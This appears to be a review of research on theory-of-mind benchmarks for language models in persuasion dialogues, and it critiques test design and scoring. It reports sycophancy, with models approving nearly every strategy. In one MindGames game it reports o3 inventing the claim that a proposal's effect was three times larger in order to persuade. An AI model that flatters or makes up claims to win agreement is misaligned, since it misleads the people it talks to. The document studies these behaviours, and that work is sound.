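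Li and colleagues use the same broad categories for a speaker's intentions and for their next strategies, five for the recommender and four for the seeker, so the two questions differ mainly in whether the model has seen the remark it must classify. A remark can belong to several categories, and the model must name all of them and no others. Scores are percentages without chain-of-thought prompting, and the last column is for the recommender's strategies.

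| | Recommender's intention | Recommender's next strategy | Seeker's intention | Seeker's next strategy | Is it effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| People | 86.3 | 87.4 | 82.7 | 85.2 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.3 | 26.8 | 59.3 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 40.5 | 24.1 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.6 | 22.1 | 58.5 | 48.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.0 | 18.9 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 32.2 |
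| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36.6 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 14.2 | 32.4 |

These models, from 2024 and 2025, all scored at least 10 points lower on predicting a speaker's next strategy than on identifying an intention the speaker had just expressed. They still scored far above chance, unlike most of the models in DialToM.

Some drop is to be expected, since nobody can be sure what a stranger will say next about a Christmas film. Surprisingly, people predicted the exact strategies in a remark they hadn't seen slightly more often than they identified the intentions in a remark they had seen. The paper doesn't explain who these people were or how they prepared, so it's unclear how far the models are behind people.

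The models did better on questions with a single answer. GPT-4o scored 92.3% on whether the seeker would watch a film (chance is 50%) and 74.7% on the recommender's beliefs (chance is 14%). Chain-of-thought prompting raised DeepSeek-V3's score on beliefs from 69.9% to 79.5%, but it lowered GPT-4o's score on the seeker's next strategy from 49.2% to 28.0%.

Every model scored below chance on the effectiveness question. The models answered "yes" about 93% of the time and correctly identified only about 7% of the ineffective strategies. Li and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a tendency to give agreeable answers. The models' error rates imply that roughly two thirds of the right answers are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher than all of them.

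The definition of an effective strategy may also affect scores. Li and colleagues picked the strategies for these questions at random. If a strategy counts as effective only when the speaker used it next, about a third of the random picks would qualify, which is close to the actual share. A model would then lose points for approving a sensible strategy that the speaker didn't choose.

GPT-4o scored 33.8% on this question and 97.6% on the corresponding one in PersuasiveToM, where the answer key seems to count every strategy as effective. A model that rated nearly every strategy as effective would get both scores, regardless of what it inferred about the listener.

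### Evidence or cues?

In DialToM and RecToM, the model chooses from a list. *ToMELP* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has it write the persuader's next message, and uses the elaboration likelihood model (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) to control what kind of message it is. According to this theory from psychology, a message can persuade people by two routes. On the central route, they examine the evidence, while on the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's authority or what other people do.

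Dana could take the central route with Leo by showing him a timetable with a bus that gets him home by eleven on Sunday, or the peripheral route by telling him that all their friends are coming. Which works better may depend on how much thought Leo is willing to give the decision.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues took 1,829 moments from PersuasiveToM's dialogues and made two versions of each. The central version gives the model six facts and three counterpoints, while the peripheral version gives it phrases that appeal to authority, social proof, liking, reciprocity or scarcity. GPT-4o drafted this material and research assistants revised it. The model also gets a description of the listener, who is either analytical and interested in evidence or short of time and inclined to rely on cues.

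The model first infers what both speakers believe, want and intend. It then picks one of four strategies and writes a message that follows the assigned route. It writes the message twice, once with its own inferences in the prompt and once without them. A language model rates each message on several scales, including how likely it is to change the listener's attitude, from 0 (unlikely) to 2 (very likely).

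| | Do the inferences fit the listener? (0–2) | Strategy correct | Attitude change without inferences (0–2) | Attitude change with inferences (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 1.83 | 61% | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.72 | 58% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.50 | 53% | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 47% | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 42% | 0.37 | 0.43 |

All five models, released between 2024 and 2025, got higher ratings with the inferences, but the average gain was only about 0.1 on a two-point scale. The gains were steadier on the peripheral route than on the central route. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing the listener helps a model directly in choosing and phrasing its cues, while on the central route the model also has to build an argument from the facts.

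The inferences also made the messages somewhat more robust. When the researchers added a contradictory, irrelevant or misleading passage, Claude Sonnet 4's messages kept 69% of their rated effect with the inferences and 57% without them. But the inferences didn't reliably keep a model on the assigned route. Models sometimes used cues when they should have argued from evidence, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that adapts better to its listener may become more persuasive while relying less on argument.

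The strategy score is a seriously flawed measure of adaptation because the correct strategy comes from the original dialogue and stays the same whether the listener is analytical or in a hurry. A model that changed its strategy to suit the listener, as functional theory of mind requires, could therefore lose points. In 572 of the 1,829 moments, the strategy scored as correct is labelled "ineffective". These labels may be mistaken, because PersuasiveToM's questions could also ask whether a strategy was *not* effective.

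The attitude ratings are weak evidence too, because no listener reads the messages. The researchers don't name the model that did the rating, and they didn't compare its ratings with people's. The model's instructions also swap the dialogues' labels for persuader and persuadee, so it may sometimes have rated the wrong person's change of mind.

It's also unclear why the inferences helped. Wang, Zhang and colleagues didn't test messages written with wrong or irrelevant inferences, so some of the gain may come from prompting the model to consider its listener. The experiment on strategies in NegotiationToM didn't resolve this either.

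### What the three tests have in common

DialToM, RecToM and ToMELP each give some reason to doubt that a model that infers people's mental states accurately will use those inferences well. In DialToM, models with nearly perfect inference scores failed to pick the real continuation. In RecToM, every model was worse at predicting strategies than at recognising intentions. In ToMELP, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred the listener's state of mind much better than Qwen2.5 7B did, but the judge rated its messages as far less persuasive.

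The size of the problem is another matter, because the tests differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| | What the model gets | What it does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialToM | Six statements about the listener | Picks a continuation | Matching the real conversation |
| RecToM | The conversation so far | Names the next strategies | Matching the next remark |
| ToMELP | The conversation, a description of the listener, and facts or cues | Writes a message | A language model's rating |

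On DialToM, DeepSeek-V3 picked the right continuation of a persuasion dialogue 10% of the time, less than half the rate of guessing. On RecToM, it correctly named the seeker's next strategies 48% of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing. The results make it look incapable of using mental states on DialToM but moderately good at it on RecToM. Hiding the conversation may explain some of the difference, and the tempting wrong continuations written by GPT-4o may explain much of the rest.

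## Do the scores measure reasoning about minds or something easier?

DeepSeek-V3's very different results on DialToM and RecToM show how much a score depends on the test's design. A model can lose or gain points for reasons that have nothing to do with understanding other minds. Researchers discovered such gains by altering stories like the one about Sally's marble.

### A bag of popcorn with the wrong label

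In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well on false-belief tests as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted, with 99% probability, that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the story that should stop Sam from believing the label. GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate":

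| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, which resembles the Sally-Anne test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But when Ullman asked where *Mark* thought it was, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. The model seems to have learned that people in such stories are mistaken, but not why.

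An extra space apparently changed one of GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag. The model correctly completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn", but in an earlier version of Ullman's paper, where the story contained a double space, it had answered incorrectly.

Ullman thinks failures like these should count for more than a high average score. A machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails at 213 × 261 has scored over 99%, but it probably memorised the answers rather than learning to multiply.

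Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) offer a good reply to this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They altered the transparent-container story step by step to find out where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what's in it. Such a model may understand that Sam's belief depends on what she sees, but still get her belief wrong because it lacks the common sense about bags needed to work out what she sees.

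Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested a larger set of altered stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was *on* a container instead of in it. An older version of GPT-3 did worse on the original stories but scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two alterations. The set had only 73 examples across five versions, but chance is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

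"Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?" takes its title from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner. GPT-4 may have relied on similar hints. Kosinski's set contained only false-belief stories, so a program that always answered that the character was wrong would have passed. Shapira and colleagues also point out that people rarely write down obvious facts, so a model may predict a surprising ending. Models trained to be helpful may treat every detail as relevant, even a label that Sam, the character in the story, can't read.

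### How newer models do

Many newer models produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested such models, including GPT-5, on alterations like Ullman's. They wrote a new task for each of Ullman's principles because his stories are public and may be in the training data. They also judged the models' explanations as well as their answers.

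They found that reasoning models handle changes to the prompt and the story consistently better. They think these models have become more reliable at finding the right solution but haven't acquired a new form of reasoning about minds. Reliability may be most of what matters to someone who wants to use a model. But Ullman had warned that a model could learn to pass his variations by covering more and more of the possible examples. Such a model might still fail on an unfamiliar kind of story.

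According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models now often pass short tests of the Sally-Anne type but still do worse than people on harder ones. The paper describes how to find out why by having a separate program, PDDL-MIND, read the story and track where everything is for the language model. If the model's errors then disappear, the benchmark was mainly testing parsing and bookkeeping, but if they remain, the model probably has trouble with beliefs. PDDL-MIND raised scores substantially, so some low scores may be poor measures of theory of mind.

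*Agentic Large Language Models* describes how criticism of the early tests led to a second generation of benchmarks, with balanced questions that can't have been in the training data. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on one such test.

### Which cues could help in a persuasion dialogue?

There are no mislabelled bags in a persuasion dialogue, but there are other cues. In PersuasiveToM, the answers to the belief questions come from the tone of a remark, so words like "intriguing" may be enough. A model can also use the position of a remark, since the persuadees in DailyPersuasion usually start out reluctant and end up agreeing. One could alter the conversation between Dana and Leo, as Ullman altered his stories, so that these cues point to the wrong answer:

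| Change to the conversation | Right answer | What the cue suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Leo says it's a lovely idea and he's sure Dana will have a wonderful time without him | Leo isn't going | His words are positive, so he's likely to go |
| Leo agrees at once, but in his last message he remembers that he has to work | Leo isn't going | People agree at the end, so he's likely to go |
| Dana's message about the last two beds never arrives | Leo doesn't know that the hut is nearly full | The message mentions two beds, so Leo thinks he has to hurry |
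| Leo's sister has told Dana that he'll stay at home whatever he says, and Dana believes her | Dana thinks Leo won't come | Leo sounds undecided, so Dana thinks he's considering it |

The last two changes are the most useful because they separate what one person knows from what the reader knows. If a model answered correctly for both the original and the altered conversations, its answers would be hard to explain by tone alone.

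In defence of the benchmarks, people also judge each other by tone. Someone who sounds keen usually is, so a model that ignored tone would understand people less well. Relying on tone becomes a problem when a model can't recognise a polite refusal, and a benchmark with few polite refusals won't show whether it can.

### When one model writes both speakers

A model that writes a whole dialogue has access to what both people are thinking. Zhang and Zhou object that this makes the conversations unrealistic because real persuasion is "double-blind", meaning the persuader can't see the persuadee's mental state and the persuadee can't see the persuader's strategy.

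In one example from DailyPersuasion, the persuadee wants to invest in a shopping mall, while the persuader recommends residential property. The persuadee never argues for the mall. They mention the city's growth, which is the persuader's own argument, and ask about "investment in the long run" just before the persuader uses a strategy called "long-term investment". The persuadee is in effect telling the persuader what to say, so a model can predict the persuader's next strategy by matching words in the persuadee's last question.

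To avoid this, Zhang and Zhou developed ToMMA, a system in which separate agents play the two roles. They used it to create CToMPersu, 6,275 dialogues in the same 35 domains as DailyPersuasion. It is based on *causal* theory of mind, which means using what you know about someone's beliefs and desires to change what they do. To stop someone from going to the post office, you can tell them that it's closed (belief) or mail their letter for them (desire). To get them to go, you have to make sure both that they think it's open and that they have a letter to send.

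ToMMA works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o takes a scenario from DailyPersuasion and writes down what the persuadee wants to do, what the persuader wants them to do instead, and the persuadee's beliefs and desires about both.
2. The two agents talk for three or four rounds. Both know the scenario, but only the persuadee knows its own beliefs and desires. The persuader has to infer them from the conversation.
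3. An observer checks the persuader's inferences and replies, and suggests improvements where they fall short.

The separation is incomplete. The prompts have the persuadee reveal a belief in one round and a desire in the next, so the persuader has a good idea of what is coming. Zhang and Zhou also assume that both sides want to resolve the issue, which makes the persuadee more open than many people would be. If the observer knows the persuadee's mental state, its suggestions may reveal some of it.

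One of the observer's corrections shows how rigid the scheme can be. The persuadee hopes for relaxation "within my budget", and the persuader replies mostly about the budget. Zhang and Zhou count this as a mistake because the budget was a belief the persuader had already addressed, while the desire was relaxation. But someone who brings up their budget again may well still be worried about it.

### What the CToMPersu evaluations found

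Zhang and Zhou had GPT-3.5 evaluate their collection and two others. In the direct evaluation, it played the persuadee and judged whether it was persuaded. In the causal evaluation, it first inferred the persuadee's belief and desire, then judged whether the persuader had addressed them.

| | Persuaded, direct evaluation | Persuaded, causal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| PersuasionForGood | 88.9% | 79.9% |
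| DailyPersuasion | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| CToMPersu | 90.8% | 82.0% |

DailyPersuasion's score drops 36 points from one evaluation to the other, while the score for PersuasionForGood, whose conversations are between people, drops only 9. Zhang and Zhou conclude that many persuadees in DailyPersuasion wouldn't be convinced by human standards, and that CToMPersu is closer to real conversation.

The result for DailyPersuasion supports their objection, but the result for CToMPersu is partly circular, because ToMMA's persuader is instructed to address the persuadee's belief and desire, and the causal evaluation gives higher scores for doing so. A high score shows that the agents followed their instructions, but it doesn't show that a real listener would be persuaded.

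PersuasionForGood also provides a check on GPT-3.5 as a judge, because its persuadees decided privately whether to donate. 54% of them gave something, a far smaller share than GPT-3.5 rated as persuaded in either evaluation. Some people may have been convinced that the charity was good and still kept their money. But GPT-3.5 also rated the human dialogues less coherent than the model-written ones, so it may not be a good judge of how people talk.

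In another experiment, three models tried to persuade a persuadee played by GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 rated all three at about 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness, but they met the causal standard in only 13% to 15% of conversations. GPT-3.5 did slightly better on that standard than GPT-4o. Zhang and Zhou see the low rates as a sign of limited theory of mind, but also suspect that the prompts and the limit on rounds affected the results.

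The most useful part of CToMPersu for a theory-of-mind benchmark may be the beliefs and desires that GPT-4o writes before the conversation. A test could use them as an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the dialogue, but it would still need a way to check that the persuadee acted on them and to establish when the persuader changed them.

### Who knows what the speaker thought?

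A reader of a transcript can only infer what a speaker had in mind. If Leo says he'd love to come but has to be back by noon on Sunday, one reader may take this as a practical problem and another as a polite excuse. Only Leo knows, and perhaps not even he does. The correct answers in a benchmark can come from three places:

| Source of the answer | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's inference | The desire labels in NegotiationToM | A successful bluff becomes the correct answer |
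| An assigned state | The campers' priorities in CaSiNo | The conversation may not reveal it, and the speaker may not act on it |
| A self-report | The private donations in PersuasionForGood | People may misremember, or give reasons they made up afterwards |

Assigned states are clearly best for priorities in a game, such as a preference for firewood, because the researchers know them and pay people to act on them. They work less well for attitudes, because researchers can't easily tell someone to sincerely doubt a charity and then lose that doubt in round three. Self-reports are probably the best available evidence for changes of that kind.

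However, the timing of the questions can affect the answers. If researchers ask Leo how he feels about the trip after each message, he has to take a position each time and may then stick to it, but if they ask only at the end, he may forget that he was ever tempted. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a benchmark that avoids this problem by having role-playing models write down their thoughts before each remark. Even strong models did worse than people on it, especially on false beliefs. But the models write these thoughts as part of the role-play, and the thoughts may not be what produced the remarks.

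### How high can a score go?

When readers disagree, no model can match all of them. In PersuasiveToM, the annotators' kappa for the persuader's intentions was 0.78. If the six possible intentions are equally common, this means that two annotators agree about 82% of the time. Suppose each annotator picks the answer that careful readers would settle on with probability $a$, and otherwise picks one of the five other options at random. Two annotators then agree if both are right, or if both make the same mistake:

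$$P_o = a^2 + \frac{(1-a)^2}{5}$$

If two annotators agree on 82% of items ($P_o = 0.82$), each gives the best answer about 90% of the time ($a \approx 0.90$). A model that always gave the best answer would score about 90% against one annotator's labels, and a model as accurate as an annotator would score about 82%. Using the majority vote of several annotators as the answer key would raise both figures.

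People scored 78% on this question, close to the score expected of someone who reads as well as the annotators. GPT-4o scored 46%, which is much too low to be explained by random disagreement, but the annotators' shared conventions could still explain it. High agreement shows that the annotators read the dialogue the same way, but they may all have misread the speaker.

A benchmark could also keep readers' disagreement in its answer key. If six out of ten readers say that Alice is neutral about the garden tour and four say that she's unlikely to go, a model that gives these answers probabilities of 60% and 40% captures the situation very well. Scoring against a single correct answer gives the model no credit for reflecting the doubt.

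### Is it enough to watch?

All these problems could be fixed without letting the model take part in a conversation, but *Position* argues that the benchmarks would still be broken. When people can predict what someone will do, we assume they use that prediction to decide how to act. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this about language models, and they tested whether models use their predictions in 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

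The model's partner always made the same move, such as rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the best reply earns 1 point per round. Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by *regret*, the number of points a player misses out on compared with the best possible play:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t^{*}$ is the reward for the best move in round $t$, $r_t$ is the reward the player got, and $T$ is the number of rounds. Random play gives a regret of about 1 per round. The researchers also calculated the regret each player would have had if it had always played the best reply to its own prediction.

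| | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had used them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played only about as well as a random player. The distilled DeepSeek model, which was trained in reasoning, played almost perfectly but predicted its partner's move correctly less than two thirds of the time. A spectator test would have ranked Llama 2 70B higher, even though it played worse. However, the DeepSeek model played worse against partners that reacted to its moves, and its regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91.

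But an interactive score can also measure something other than theory of mind, because a model can play poorly even when it knows what its partner will do. In another version, the researchers told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, three times that of the simple program, which had to learn everything from experience. Once you know that your partner will play rock, you need only the rules to choose paper. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long record of earlier rounds.

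Gong, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, also criticise tests in which a model reads a story and answers multiple-choice questions as an outsider. They instead used interactions to test four techniques for improving theory of mind, with four real-world datasets and a user study.

Tests with users can include what the person talking to the model wants from it, which a transcript leaves out. If Leo is annoyed, he may want Dana to notice and apologise, or to drop the subject. A correct label for his mood doesn't settle which reply he would prefer. The false-belief test was never designed to measure such preferences, and adapting it for language models doesn't change that.

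### Why keep spectator tests?

Spectator tests have two advantages that are hard to replace. Every model reads the same dialogues, so a difference in scores can't come from one model having had an easier partner. The tests are also cheaper to run, because researchers can reuse one set of labelled dialogues for every new model, while an interactive test needs new conversations each time and often new participants.

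The third advantage of questions is that they help diagnose errors. If a model fails to persuade Leo, it may have failed to infer his worry about Sunday, or it may have inferred the worry and not acted on it. Asking the model about the worry can distinguish the two. Riemer and colleagues likewise needed a prediction test to show that Llama 2 had the information it needed and didn't use it.

Riemer and colleagues also concede that prediction alone is enough in some applications. A negotiator might use a model to predict what the other side wants, then decide alone what to offer, though they add that such a user would usually welcome a recommendation too. Some prediction errors also do more harm than others. If the model is wrong about Leo's opinion of tents, Dana loses nothing, but if it is wrong about his Sunday deadline, she may lose the whole trip. An ordinary accuracy score counts both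 mistakes equally.

### Checks that would make a score more convincing

Suppose a model scores 70% on a three-option question about whether a persuadee is likely to agree. Guessing would score 33%, so the model seems to have covered a little over half of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. Apart from GPT-4's result on NegotiationToM, the figures in the following checks are invented, but they show how the interpretation could change:

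- Compare the model with programs that don't read. Always giving the most common answer might score 45%. Going only by the position in the dialogue might score 60%. The model would then have covered only a quarter of the distance from the better program to a perfect score.
- Remove the dialogue. If the model scores 50% with nothing but the question and the options, their wording gives away some of the answers. It is also worth removing only the persuadee's remarks. If the score then falls from 70% to just 65%, the model was barely using what the persuadee said.
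- Reword the questions. GPT-4's score on desires in NegotiationToM varied by 43 points with the form of the question. One could ask each question in three wordings and count it as correct only if all three answers are right. If the score drops from 70% to 45%, many of the right answers depended on the wording.
- Change the facts. For each ordinary dialogue, add one with a polite refusal or a message that never arrives, and require the model to get both right. Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing an easy question with a hard one in this way.
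- Do the bookkeeping for the model. In a negotiation, this could mean adding a verified list of who has offered what. If the score rises from 70% to 90%, most of the errors came from losing track of the offers.
- Ask the speakers. The persuadees could report their attitude privately, some after the second round and others after the third, so that nobody has to answer repeatedly. Suppose the model agrees with these reports 60% of the time, and people who read the same transcripts agree with them 65% of the time. The model would then be only five points behind human readers, even if it was much further behind on the annotators' labels.

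## Can a model find out what its listener wants and persuade accordingly?

Dana knows about Leo's Sunday deadline because he mentioned it. Otherwise, she would have had to ask. Planning theory of mind includes finding out what someone knows and wants, so a test of it needs a listener who doesn't volunteer this information. Moore and colleagues built such a listener for MindGames, a game in which a persuader has eight messages to win the listener over to one of three proposals. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview on it in 2025. In 2026, they tested the more advanced o3 and added two experiments with human listeners.

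As in their criticism of spectator tests, they distinguish *causal* theory of mind, which is understanding how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, from *associative* theory of mind, which is having learned which cues go with which behaviour. If Dana mentions the last two beds because that sort of remark usually works, she needs only associative theory of mind. If she works out that Leo will come once he believes he can be home by noon, she needs a causal model of him. Planning theory of mind uses causal understanding in an interaction.

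### Two facts that win and two that lose

Each proposal in MindGames increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three attributes. In the scenario about AI policy, the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. Other scenarios concern the Moon, ocean energy, education and school lunches. The listener likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, and should choose the proposal that best suits these preferences.

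Three proposals with three attributes make nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the listener lacks four of them. The researchers generated the games so that:

- with the five facts it starts with, the listener prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want
- with all nine facts, it prefers another proposal the persuader doesn't want
- with the five facts and two particular others, it prefers the persuader's proposal.

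The persuader therefore has to disclose two facts that help its case and withhold two that hurt it. Praising the right proposal isn't enough, and disclosing all the facts backfires.

In the AI-policy example, the persuader wants Proposal A. The listener likes all three attributes and initially prefers Proposal C. In the table, a proposal gains one point for each effect the listener likes and loses one for each effect the listener dislikes. The starting totals are invented to fit the rules of the game.

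| What the listener learns | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (a tie, so it keeps its earlier choice) |
| C reduces safety and control | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B speeds up development and increases public trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

A persuader who stops after the second fact wins. One who goes on to describe B loses, although everything they say is true.

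Moore and colleagues vary whether the persuader is shown what the listener knows and likes. In the revealed condition, the persuader has this information on screen and can persuade the listener with a single message containing the two winning facts. In the hidden condition, it has to ask questions such as "What do you know about the proposals?" and "Which attributes do you like?", then work out how the listener would react to each fact before disclosing any.

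### What random disclosure would achieve

A persuader who talks at random wins much less than a third of the games, even though there are three proposals to choose from, because the listener rejects the persuader's proposal both at the start and when it has all the information.

Moore and colleagues calculate it by imagining a persuader that makes $n$ disclosures, each a fact picked at random, with repeats allowed. The persuader wins if it has disclosed both winning facts and neither losing one. Each disclosure avoids the two losing facts with probability 7/9, so all $n$ do with probability $(7/9)^n$.

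That leaves seven harmless facts, including the two winning ones. The chance that a given winning fact never comes up is $(6/7)^n$. Subtracting this from 1 once for each winning fact counts the cases where both are missing twice, so one has to add $(5/7)^n$ back. Multiplying the result by $(7/9)^n$ and simplifying gives:

$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

A persuader who discloses facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins 2.5% of the time with two disclosures and at most 7.5% of the time, with six. With more than six, the persuader becomes too likely to reveal a losing fact. Avoiding repetition would hardly help, since disclosing four or five different facts at random wins 7.9% of the time. Moore and colleagues used 10% as the chance level in the first experiment and 7.5% in the other two. They acknowledge that a persuader could beat these figures with a simple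 rule of thumb, so doing better than chance doesn't prove planning theory of mind.

### A listener that only answers questions

The listener in the first experiment is a bot that treats every fact it is given as true, answers questions truthfully and gives no information unless asked. GPT-4o detects the questions and facts in each message, and a fixed rule then determines the bot's choice. Emotional appeals and appeals to authority have no effect.

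The April 2025 version of o3 played about 200 games in each condition. OpenAI has since replaced it, so its scores don't describe the company's current models. For comparison, the researchers reused data from 2025, when 124 people recruited online played 202 games with the bot's mind hidden and 199 with it revealed, earning a dollar for each win.

| | Success | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game |
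|---|---|---|---|
| o3, mind hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, mind hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, mind revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| People, mind revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The model o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out the bot's knowledge and preferences, but it won about three times as often as people did when it was given that information. On average, people did about equally well in both conditions, though some participants never won and others won every game.

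o1-preview had shown the same pattern in 2025, winning 78% of games with the bot's mind revealed. Its score with the mind hidden is less clear. Moore and colleagues put it 11 points below the human score, which would be about 18%, but also 68 points below its own revealed score, which would be about 10%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won around 70% of revealed games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. With the mind hidden, they all did about as badly as o1-preview.

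o1-preview seems to have done poorly because it disclosed facts too early. It disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5 and asked more questions. No person had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight, whereas the models' success rate hardly rose during a game. When the mind was hidden, o1-preview disclosed so much in about an eighth of its games that it could no longer win, which almost never happened when the mind was revealed.

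In one game, for example, o3 opened by praising Proposal A for speeding up development and increasing public trust, both of which the bot disliked. It also mentioned that B would slow development, which for this bot counted in B's favour. o3 didn't ask about the bot's preferences until its fourth message. When the bot replied that it disliked speed and trust, o3 argued that faster progress would have long-term benefits. Later, it claimed that A's effect on safety was three times as large as its other effects, although the game doesn't assign sizes to effects. The bot didn't change its mind.

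### People in place of the bot

In the second experiment, people played the listener. They were assigned the same kind of preferences as the bot and earned a dollar if they chose the best proposal according to those preferences. In the third experiment, listeners had their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. For example, if someone said they would like public trust in language models to increase, the researchers recorded a preference for more public trust. Persuaders could now also try to change what a listener cared about.

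The second experiment had 152 participants and the third had 79, some as persuaders and some as listeners. The table includes only the games that Moore and colleagues kept for their main analysis.

| | Games | Success | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assigned values** | | | | |
| o3, mind hidden | 43 | 51% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People, mind hidden | 44 | 34% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
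| o3, mind revealed | 35 | 66% | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| People, mind revealed | 62 | 35% | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| **Own values** | | | | |
| o3, mind hidden | 23 | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People, mind hidden | 57 | 37% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| o3, mind revealed | 18 | 94% | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| People, mind revealed | 48 | 54% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

When the listener's mind was hidden, o3 persuaded the bot 6% of the time and people 51% and 43% of the time in the two experiments, although it asked far fewer questions. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in both experiments when the listener's mind was revealed, but in neither when it was hidden.

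Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as the human listeners. In the second experiment, with the mind hidden, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. With the mind revealed, it would have done so in 17% of o3's games and 0% of people's. In the third experiment, with both conditions combined, the bot would have chosen the proposal in 12% of o3's games and 4% of people's, while the human listeners had agreed in 66% and 45%, respectively.

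### The argument that persuasion and planning come apart

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion and planning theory of mind are separable. Their argument has three steps:

1. Beating the bot with its mind hidden requires planning theory of mind, and o3 does no better than chance. It therefore shows no evidence of having this ability.
2. o3 nevertheless persuades people who play the bot's part, with hardly any questions about what they know or want.
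3. It also persuades people who act on their own values, so the result isn't limited to role-play.

They think people are easier to persuade partly because they cooperate. A listener might ask, "What impact will that have on the environment?", which reveals a concern the bot would not have volunteered. But they argue that cooperation can't fully explain this. If the listeners' hints had led persuaders to the winning facts, those facts would also have convinced the bot. Persuaders must also have used other means, such as rhetoric or changing what the listener valued.

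The human persuaders asked 6.1 questions per game against the bot, but only 1.6 and 1.3 against people. Moore and colleagues infer that people can plan with theory of mind but rarely do when something easier works. They therefore warn that a high score on an ordinary persuasion test may reflect the listeners' weaknesses more than the persuader's understanding of them. They also predict that people may do better than o3 with listeners who think arguments through (the central route of the elaboration likelihood model), but they haven't tested this.

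The title of the 2026 paper *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* claims more than the first step can support. o3's failure to beat the bot shows that it didn't use planning theory of mind in that game, but it may still have the ability and may have used it with people.

### Why else might o3 have failed against the bot?

Moore and colleagues concede that o3 could behave this way because it plans poorly over several steps, has limited working memory or has trouble keeping track of what it knows. They also concede that the bot may put o3 at a disadvantage by not cooperating the way people do in conversation. o3 has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people offer relevant information without being asked.

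Four variants of the game from 2025 help to narrow down the explanation, though o1-preview played each only 20 times. All of them had the bot's mind hidden:

- A hint explained that the persuader might ask about the listener's knowledge and preferences, and could assume the answers were truthful. This didn't improve success.
- An example of a perfectly played game raised success to 60%, from about 20% without it.
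- A fixed menu of possible questions and disclosures raised it to 80%, as high as when the mind was revealed.
- In a version without mental language, the persuader was a scientist who needed an automated system to approve an experiment. Moore and colleagues report no gain in success like those from the example game and the menu.

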